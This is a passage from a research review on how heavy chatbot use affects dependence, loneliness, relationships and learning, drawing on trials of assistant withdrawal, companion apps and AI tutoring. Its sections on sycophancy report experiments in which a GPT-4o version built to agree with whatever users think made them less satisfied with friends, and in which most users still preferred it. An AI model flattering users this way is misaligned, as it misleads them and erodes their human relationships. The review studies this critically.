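Many studies of heavy chatbot use borrow their concepts from research on gambling and gaming. They look for use that dominates a person's thoughts, a need for more of it to get the same effect (tolerance), distress on stopping (withdrawal), and disruption to the rest of life. A review of this research, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, notes that some researchers directly apply psychiatry's criteria for behavioural addiction to generative AI, although there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

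Borrowed questionnaires don't always measure dependence on AI well. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see their own dependence on AI, found that participants on average disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales. Their descriptions of their own behaviour also didn't match some of the measures, particularly those based on time spent.

In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) defend the addiction framework, arguing that intensive chatbot use can work like a behavioural addiction and, in vulnerable people, contribute to psychiatric crises. Their article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, which are a reason to study such patients but don't show how many there are.

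The reactions that look most like addiction come from users of companion apps. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reacted with grief, anger and distress, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The respondents came from social media groups for fans of such apps, so they were probably more attached than most users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a newer study in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality.

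Grief is different from withdrawal, however. A smoker who has run out of one brand will feel better with another. Users who mourn an altered companion can still chat for as many hours as before, often in the same app, but this doesn't console them because they miss a particular character. This is closer to losing a friend than to running out of a drug. It can be just as painful, and it is emotional dependence if the person needed the companion for comfort, but it isn't good evidence of addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people form meaningful connections with them, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment in the psychological sense or a distinct behavioural addiction.

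Kirk and colleagues' results only partly fit the addiction model. The warm versions became less engaging with repetition, which resembles tolerance, but the warmest version put people off, and the trial didn't test whether anyone sought out more. People with a severe addiction continue despite serious harm, but Kirk and colleagues found no such harm on average. They think displacement may be a better description, meaning that time with the AI does little damage in itself but replaces activities that would do the person more good, such as sleep, exercise or seeing friends. They add that their sample came from the general population, and that reports of mental health crises suggest AI can harm some vulnerable users more directly.

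Their trial doesn't directly show displacement either. Ten minutes of use a day can't displace much, and people who used the warm versions did not end up with worse social health than people who used the cool ones. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence. Their participants spent more time socialising when they gave up assistants for two weeks, even though most had used AI mainly to get things done.

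Displacement can also begin without any emotional draw to the assistant. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people can come to need an assistant for comfort through routine, practical use. A person who asks for help with an awkward email may find the reply unexpectedly kind, bring the assistant a personal problem the next time, and gradually stop taking such problems to other people. No study has yet followed people through all of these steps.

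An assistant can displace other activities without being addictive. Addiction is about whether a user could stop, whereas displacement depends on what they would otherwise be doing, which might be watching television or phoning a friend. Nadia, for example, could give up her assistant tomorrow and feel only irritated. A dependence questionnaire would show no problem, even though she and her sister used to talk most weeks and no longer do.

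## Effects on loneliness and on relationships with other people

An assistant could change its user's relationships in several ways. It can answer questions that she used to take to someone else, as Nadia's did, until the two of them have little reason to talk. It can be so patient and agreeable that friends start to seem demanding by comparison. It can also help by getting the invoices done by five, which leaves her evening free to see friends, or by replying at three in the morning, which may comfort her if she has nobody to wake.

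These routes would have different effects, so researchers can partly tell them apart. If assistants mostly replace human company, users who stop using them should see more of other people. If assistants mostly free up time, users who stop should have more work and less time for their friends. If assistants raise the standard by which users judge other people, users may see their friends as often as before but enjoy it less.

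### Two weeks without an assistant

Zhao and colleagues tested the first two predictions by taking assistants away from people who already used them. Between May and July 2026, they studied 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Most used it for practical tasks, and a fifth said they had never used AI socially. The researchers randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to give them up for one day. The one-day break made the comparison group's experience more like the other group's, which should reduce participants' temptation to give the answers the researchers seemed to want. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices. Of the people who finished the two weeks, 81% followed the rule throughout.

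The table gives the difference between the groups over the two weeks, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks off | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Social interactions each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No (p = 0.077) |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
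| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

The gap in daily socialising widened over the two weeks. People without AI did not work longer hours, so there was no sign that assistants had been freeing up time for friends. People felt a little less lonely, but there was no detectable change in mood or general wellbeing, perhaps because two weeks is short or because the drop in loneliness was so small. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19.

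Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.30. The effect had not disappeared, but the two intervals overlap so much that it may not have grown.

Zhao and colleagues also asked the people who had given up AI for two weeks how their social lives had changed. About 42% described an improvement, and about as many described little or no change. Only 7.7% said they had turned to other people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes, while 18.8% had sought out company in general and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions away from their devices. Direct replacement of the kind that happened to Nadia therefore accounts for a small part of what people noticed, though some may have missed it, as she did. Some of the benefit may come from looking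 at a screen less. Zhao and colleagues point out that people who give up social media also tend to do more offline.

Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the size of the drop did not depend on how many minutes a day they had used AI. This fits a slow loss of contact, like Nadia's, better than it fits people spending an evening chatting with AI instead of going out. But people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

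The trial has several weaknesses. The social outcomes are all self-reported, by people who knew how long they had gone without AI. Participants could earn an $80 bonus for stopping for two weeks, compared with $5.71 for one day, and the larger bonus may have inclined them to conclude that stopping did them good. If so, we might also expect them to report better moods, but they didn't.

Dropout is a more serious concern. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If people with busy social lives were the most likely to drop out of the one-day group, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and the effect would look bigger than it is. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical correction, but this works only if the data they collected explain who left. Only about 70% of the original participants answered the follow-up.

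At the follow-up, people who had given up AI for two weeks said they were still using it much less than the comparison group (by 0.43 standard deviations). But the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared show no clear difference in messages, sessions or time. Although the records are noisy and could hide a real fall, the mismatch is a reason for some caution about participants' reports of socialising too. If use really did return to normal, something else kept loneliness down, such as a revived habit of ringing people up.

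Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, but the effect they found was a third of that size. They also changed their main analysis from a comparison at the end of the trial to one covering the full two weeks, though they report that the original method gives estimates of similar size. They accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who rely on it most. OpenAI paid for the participants' compensation through a research grant but had no part in the design or analysis. Despite these limitations, the trial is the best evidence available on ordinary assistants, because participants were randomly assigned to stop using AI and most had not been using it for company.

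### Agreeable assistants and less satisfying friends

The idea that assistants raise users' standards for other people comes mainly from five experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They first asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. Participants wanted understanding and encouragement much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both.

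Another 391 people then discussed a real problem of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version agreed with and supported whatever the user thought, while the neutral version laid out several points of view. Participants rated the sycophantic version no higher for information, but higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel valued (d = 0.73), which were the things people had said they wanted from their friends.

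In the third experiment, 592 people named the person they would normally consult about their problem, then discussed it with one of the two versions. Those who talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The second effect also moves people slightly towards replacing friends with the assistant, since someone who feels they have talked enough has less reason to call a friend.

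None of this shows what happens to actual friendships, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters on which easy agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), but they spent just as much time with other people. They became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family.

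How understood people felt may explain the difference in satisfaction. With the neutral version, people felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version, that lead shrank to 0.13. The sycophantic group did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did, so the lead seems to have shrunk mainly because they felt better understood by the AI. Statistically, the smaller lead accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, although the study did not randomise how understood people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues also considered whether a flattering AI turns users against the people they are quarrelling with, but a separate experiment with 1,099 people found no increase in blame after one conversation.

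Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure, so the result deserves less confidence than a main outcome. The group without AI did not take the weekly surveys that measured it, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic version lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The neutral version was also less warm than a normal product, because a second model removed any affirming language from its replies. Commercial assistants probably fall between the two, so a user who chose a less flattering one could expect a difference smaller than 0.20.

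These results also do not contradict the deactivation trial. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of having an assistant, while Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of an assistant's manner. Ibrahim and colleagues' two groups spent similar amounts of time with an AI, so any time it took from friends would have been about the same in both.

In the last experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that it gave better advice. If a developer let users choose, many would get the style that was associated with lower satisfaction elsewhere. This is another problem with using approval to measure benefit.

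### Surveys that last a year

Three weeks is a short time in which to observe changes in a friendship. The longer studies follow people who chose how much to use chatbots, so their results are harder to interpret.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in four countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the 2,149 participants were in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and that 979 of them completed all four surveys. In any one survey, 26–30% reported social use of chatbots. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, which people also do with ordinary assistants.

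In Folk and Dunn's surveys, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use had increased then tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This second result, which would suggest that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other, appeared only on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again tended to use chatbots more at the next survey, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and caution against drawing strong conclusions.

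Major life events did not predict more chatbot use. This counts somewhat against the explanation that an upheaval, such as a breakup or a house move, made people both lonelier and more eager to talk to a chatbot. But a list of life events would not include slower changes that could have the same effect, such as a friendship fading.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, after controlling for their earlier wellbeing and current use. But heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users at the end, and heavy users at the end spent less time with people face to face and had lower wellbeing.

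Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people and so lowering wellbeing. But they measured final chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing in the same survey. So although the study lasted a year, this result doesn't show which change came first, and it fits equally well with people using chatbots more because they have fewer friends to see. The link is also weak. A person one standard deviation higher in chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.15 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in wellbeing of 0.02 to 0.03.

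Most of the people who didn't return had left the website that recruited them, but people with lower wellbeing at the start were still more likely to come back. We therefore can't read the difference in average life satisfaction, 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, as a year's decline, because the first figure covers everyone and the second only those who returned. Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout in their main analyses, as far as their data allowed.

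### Replika users on Reddit

A quasi-experiment approximates a randomised trial by comparing people who took up a product with similar people who didn't. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with public Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. For 1,984 people who had written about "my Replika", they compared posts from the year before and the year after each person first appeared in a Replika forum. The comparison groups came from forums about assistants such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, and about films and cute animals. They matched people on how often they posted, the words they used, and signs of distress in their earlier posts.

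They then used difference-in-differences. Suppose lonely posts rise from 1% to 2% among Replika users, and from 1% to 1.4% in a comparison group. The second rise is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the remaining 0.6 percentage points are the estimated effect of Replika. In the real data, the extra rise in lonely language was 0.44 to 0.58 points, depending on the comparison group, and the extra rise in language suggesting suicidal thoughts was 0.61 to 1.39 points. Signs of depression rose too, and people wrote more about relationships.

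The method works only if the groups would have changed in the same way without companions, and there is good reason to doubt that here. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* notes that interviewees often turned to companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Two people can match perfectly on last year's posts, and then one of them loses her husband in December and downloads Replika in January. Her posts will probably become sadder whether or not the app harms her.

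The starting date is also uncertain, because it is the date of a person's first post in a Replika forum. She may have used the app for months by then, and trouble with the app may have prompted her to post. Someone who writes in that forum that her Replika keeps her company on lonely evenings is also using lonely language without necessarily being lonelier than before. If such posts count, the measure will tend to rise as soon as people start discussing the app.

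Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps. One said that Replika was enough for her and that she no longer saw the need for friends. She had tried to put people first, but usually ended up in bed chatting to Replika. Another had run out of things to say to a friend, so he practised on a chatbot character who resembled her and found that this helped him organise his thoughts. Companion apps seem to have replaced friends for the first user and helped the second with a friendship, but a sample of 18 people recruited from social media can't show which effect is more common.

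### Evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a friendly chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The average loneliness score fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot (d = 0.25) and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to another person (d = 0.24). It rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing, and did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube. People who talked to the chatbot felt less lonely afterwards than they had expected to.

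The groups were small, with 54 people talking to what they knew was a chatbot and 46 talking to a person. About half of those recruited were excluded for failing a comprehension question, though the results held when De Freitas and colleagues included them. In another experiment, a chatbot reduced loneliness consistently over a week. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

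*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a longer study in which college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks ended with better emotional and general wellbeing than students who were not given the app. It also cites research in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to keep them from suicide. These are self-reports from people who like the product, and nobody knows what they would have done without it. But if the app did help even some of them in this way, those few people benefited enormously, and a study of average loneliness would not show it.

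Surveys of companion users don't uniformly link closeness to an AI with loneliness. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups by their type of bond with it. Three-quarters of them had named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. The most closely bonded group was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for the least bonded. However, that group included only about 30 people (6.5% of the sample), and the type of bond explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness. It explained 34% of the variation in how far people felt that AI met their need for closeness, so a person can evidently feel cared for by an AI and still be about as lonely as everyone else. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes likewise found that usage did not directly predict loneliness among 404 regular users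 of companion chatbots.

The case for AI companionship looks strongest for people with few alternatives. Nadia talked to her assistant instead of calling her sister, who would have answered. A housebound man whose friends have died would not be giving up calls like that, so even modest comfort from an assistant is a gain.

Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research that linked heavy chatbot use and frequent self-disclosure to lower wellbeing, particularly among people who lacked support offline. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that one researcher compared AI companionship to a "social snack", which is appealing in the short term but lacks what people need in the long term. These findings don't yet show that chatbots cause harm, because people chose how much to use them and the most troubled may have used them most. A randomised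 trial among isolated people could test whether chatbot use lowers wellbeing. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with weaker social networks reacted differently to sycophancy.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because lonely people seek out chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues cite a survey in which students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student, though they felt the app gave them strong support.

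A gap like that can appear even if chatbots have no effect at all. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students are lonely, and half of the lonely students befriend a chatbot, as do a fifth of the others. There are then 260 users, of whom 100 (38%) are lonely, and 740 non-users, of whom 100 (14%) are lonely. Users are nearly three times as likely to be lonely, though the chatbot has made nobody lonelier. Even if it had helped 20 of the lonely users to stop being lonely, 31% of users would still be lonely, more than twice the share among non-users. Folk and Dunn found that isolation predicts later chatbot use, which suggests that real gaps may arise partly in this way.

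The experiments disagree for a different reason: they compare AI with different alternatives. The 15-minute study compared the chatbot with activities the researchers had chosen, such as sitting alone, and participants were not free to ring a friend. In the deactivation trial, people could spend the time as they liked and take their questions elsewhere, and some went to other people. A chatbot can therefore be better than sitting alone for 15 minutes but worse than what a person would otherwise have done over a fortnight.

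Both results can be true of the same person. Suppose a chat lowers a woman's loneliness by 7 points for two hours each evening. Averaged over 16 waking hours, that is a drop of about 0.9 points. If the chats also lead her to call her friends less often, and this makes her 2 points lonelier all day, she is about 1.1 points lonelier overall. She would still be right that every chat made her feel better, and measuring her loneliness before and after any one of them would show an improvement.

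Trials that give everyone an AI also lack a comparison group without one. In the month-long trial of warm and cool assistants, warmth made no measurable difference to people's social health. But if talking to any AI for ten minutes a day weakened people's relationships, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The 28-day ChatGPT trial had the same limitation.

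Taking AI away from people doesn't quite measure the effect of having it. Someone who has agreed to go without it for two weeks knows when the trial will end, and may make an effort to call her brother for a recipe instead of asking an assistant. After six months, she might use a search engine and be no more likely to call him than when she had AI. In the deactivation trial, the gap in socialising was still growing at the end of the two weeks, which is mild evidence that the effect wasn't just early enthusiasm. Nobody has yet kept people off assistants long enough to find out whether the effect lasts.

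## Learning and persistence when an assistant supplies answers

An assistant can affect what people learn to do for themselves. Students, trainees and people in new jobs often give an assistant tasks they haven't yet learned to do, and may miss the practice that would have taught them.

A student who solves (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 by hand has to start with the subtraction, rewriting 1/2 as 4/8 to get 3/8, then multiply to get 15/48 and simplify to 5/16. At each step she recalls a rule and decides whether it applies, as she will have to on the next problem. Mistakes also help. If she subtracts the tops and bottoms separately, she gets 6/6, and she may notice that taking a half away from 7/8 can't leave a whole.

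An assistant that replies "5/16" removes all of these steps. If it adds a clear explanation, she can follow each line and feel that she understands, without finding out whether she could have produced any of it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people do better later if they recall or work out an answer than if they read it. It also cites studies of older tutoring software, in which students who clicked through the hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less.

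Effort only helps if it goes into the thing being learned. A physics student who uses a calculator for long division loses practice at long division but has more attention left for physics. A student who asks an assistant how to start a problem still has most of the work to do.

### Fraction problems with GPT-5, then without

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay didn't depend on the answers, and participants could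 skip any problem, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

The second trial repeated the first with 667 people and a better design. The third gave 201 people passages to read from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The table shows the average share of the three unaided problems that people solved or skipped.

| Trial | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
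|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second trial | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first trial's estimate of the loss is probably too high. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people with GPT-5 could reach three by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. If everyone removed had stayed in and solved none of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 0.55. That assumption is extreme, but it means this trial alone can't establish a loss.

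In the second trial, Liu and colleagues excluded about 12% of each group based on a short pretest. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked solutions that everyone had already seen, and removed it at the same point as they removed GPT-5 from the other group. The gap in solve rates shrank to 6 percentage points (d = 0.20, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.36), and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). This better-controlled fraction trial therefore supports a small loss of performance from using GPT-5, but leaves it unclear whether persistence also declined.

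Skipping rose clearly in the reading trial, where Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip. Adults don't become much better readers over five practice questions, so the AI group can't have missed much learning. They probably tried less hard once GPT-5 was removed. This supports the claim about persistence, but it also suggests the effect could be short-lived. The AI group lost a tool that did the work for them, which is more annoying than losing a sidebar of test-taking tips, as the comparison group did, and that annoyance may be gone by the next morning.

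Liu and colleagues suggest two other reasons people might give up sooner. After an assistant has answered several problems in seconds, spending two minutes on one may feel unreasonably slow. People who haven't worked alone also don't find out what they can manage. The trials did not test either explanation.

### The people who asked for answers

In the second fraction trial, 61% of the AI group said they used GPT-5 mainly to get answers, 27% said they used it for hints or clarification, and 12% said they didn't use it. Those who asked for answers later solved 65% of the unaided problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the comparison group, so the loss was concentrated in people who had asked for answers.

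This doesn't show that asking for answers caused the loss, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who never used it solved 89% of the problems, well above the comparison group's 77%. They can't have learned anything from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. If so, the people who asked for answers were probably weaker or less motivated than average.

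The pretest showed no significant differences between these groups, but it had only three easy problems, so it measured ability only roughly. Liu and colleagues also compared people with their own pretest results. Those who asked for answers did 11 percentage points worse than on the pretest, while the comparison group hardly changed. This is better evidence because it accounts for initial differences in ability. But someone who was already getting bored might both ask for answers and stop trying when the problems got harder.

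### A school trial with two kinds of tutor

To find out whether the answers themselves harm learning, researchers have to control who can get them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues came close to this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a study at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

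The school had put students into classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three ways to practise. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was also given correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer. The table shows estimated average scores out of 100.

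| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam loss was 5.4 marks, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which is similar to the loss in the second fraction trial.

GPT Base was also often wrong. When the researchers repeatedly sent it its users' most common message, "What is the answer?", it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. But its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had little effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem, so Bastani and colleagues mainly blame copying. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school maths, so they should mislead students less, but students who copy from them will also get the right answer more often.

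GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged. Its safeguards seem to have prevented the drop in exam scores seen with GPT Base. Unlike GPT Base, it both had the right solutions and withheld them, so the trial can't show exactly how much each safeguard contributed.

Students did not notice these effects. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done. If Bastani and colleagues had relied on students' own judgement, they would have missed the harm from GPT Base and credited GPT Tutor with a benefit it didn't have.

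### Programmers learning a new library

Adults at work face a similar choice, usually with a deadline and no teacher. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

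The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 out of 27 points, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is fairly large (d = 0.74), but with 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant also did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

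The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical person with AI ran into only one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so people had to understand it better to fix them. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which fits the idea that fixing errors helped people learn. Extra typing didn't seem to help, since people who copied the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

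Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of participants' screens and grouped the AI users by how they worked. Twelve ended up leaving the coding or debugging to the assistant, and their groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another 12 asked about concepts or asked for explanations of the code, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The group that averaged 86% had only two people, who had the assistant write the code and then asked follow-up questions until they understood it. As in the fraction trial, people chose their own approach, so the most curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more.

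All participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it at work the next day, though real jobs also have deadlines. Shen and Tamkin did not test a coding agent, but they expect a bigger loss with agents, which can carry out a whole task and leave the programmer less to do.

Participants in online trials may use AI when they aren't supposed to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about a quarter did so despite a warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked people not to use AI, so hidden use may have distorted their results.

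### Access without a clear loss

In August 2026, Maier and colleagues had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then solve six alone. People who practised with an assistant solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who practised without one, and the difference was not significant.

This doesn't contradict the earlier trials. These two groups had only 283 people in total, so the estimate is imprecise. Judging by the published averages and the spread of scores, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 5. The 6-point loss in the larger fraction trial is well within that range.

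The assistant also worked differently, giving advice on how to approach a problem and stating the full answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. Of the people who had it without any further intervention, 39% asked for a full answer, whereas 61% of the GPT-5 users in the earlier trial said they used it mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues think having to ask may have put people off. They had also told everyone beforehand that the test would be without AI, which gave people a reason to practise, whereas Liu and colleagues removed GPT-5 without warning.

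The trial was designed mainly to test two ways of discouraging people from asking for answers. One was metacognitive feedback, information that helps people judge their own thinking. After each problem, a language model wrote a short note on how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for next. The other was a points system. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

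The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the answer to a given problem (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem (odds ratio 1.51, 95% interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant under the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had chosen in advance, but would narrowly miss significance under the usual two-sided tests. The groups that received feedback scored 0.67 and 0.64, about the same as people who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a loss, but it produced no clear gain.

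The points system had no detectable effect on test scores or on requests for full answers, but it made people less likely to ask for any help. They may have avoided useful hints as well, even though they lost no points for hints.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) examines how long people think before asking for help. In the study, 124 American graduates worked on puzzles that required putting six objects in order according to five rules. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of help, and then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that revealed the correct place of one object per request. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 or 0.18 points, depending on the group.

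People's speed improved most without AI, rising by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. The difference between no AI and cheap AI did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the final phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-AI group took longer.

Wu and colleagues then estimated each person's gain in skill from their accuracy and speed before and after the middle phase. People who spent a larger share of the time working before their first request for help tended to gain more, although the 95% interval (0.002 to 0.246) only just excludes zero. The number of requests did not predict the gain. In their model, one extra minute of independent work out of the 20 goes with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards.

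This suggests trying a problem before asking for help, but people chose when to ask, and those who were making progress had less reason to ask. Singh and colleagues tested the advice in a trial with 97 graduate students, some of whom received AI hints only after making their own attempt. Those students did not learn significantly more than students who could ask at any time.

### From 15 minutes to years of use

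A 15-minute trial can show that easy access to answers makes people perform worse on their own immediately afterwards, but not whether the loss lasts until the next day or whether small losses add up over hundreds of sessions.

When people do worse after losing access to an assistant, how long the effect lasts depends on its cause. If the cause is missed practice, the gap should remain until they practise. Someone who copies answers for three years might then reach algebra without being able to handle fractions. If the cause is irritation at losing a helpful tool, the effect may be gone by the next day and need not grow with use. Retesting the same people a day or a week later would help to separate these explanations.

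Students outside a trial can also change their habits. They may stop copying after failing a mock exam, or copy more when they have three essays due. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled the results of many studies and found no significant difference between the effects of shorter and longer interventions. But the studies it compared had different students and tests, so this is weak evidence about what happens to one student over several years.

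In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education, only 52 of which met their standard for showing cause and effect. Most of the 52 concern tools for students. They conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand new material than when they use it to produce their work, although results are inconsistent for both uses. They found no evidence yet on whether any gains last over the long term.

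Some of the disagreement is about whether an assistant should hold back answers. In a trial included in the review, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 give 199 American college students feedback on practice tasks. Students who received the answer and an explanation at once did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. Bastani and colleagues' results suggest that holding back answers helps, but their GPT Tutor used guidance from the students' own teachers, while the hints in Cao and colleagues' trial came from the model. If those hints were poor, students may have learned more from a good explanation.

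Walker and colleagues also describe a trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical subject and wrote an essay about it, with or without generative AI. Those with AI knew more about the subject both immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who had mainly used AI to draft the essay wrote better essays at the time, but that advantage disappeared when they later wrote one without it.

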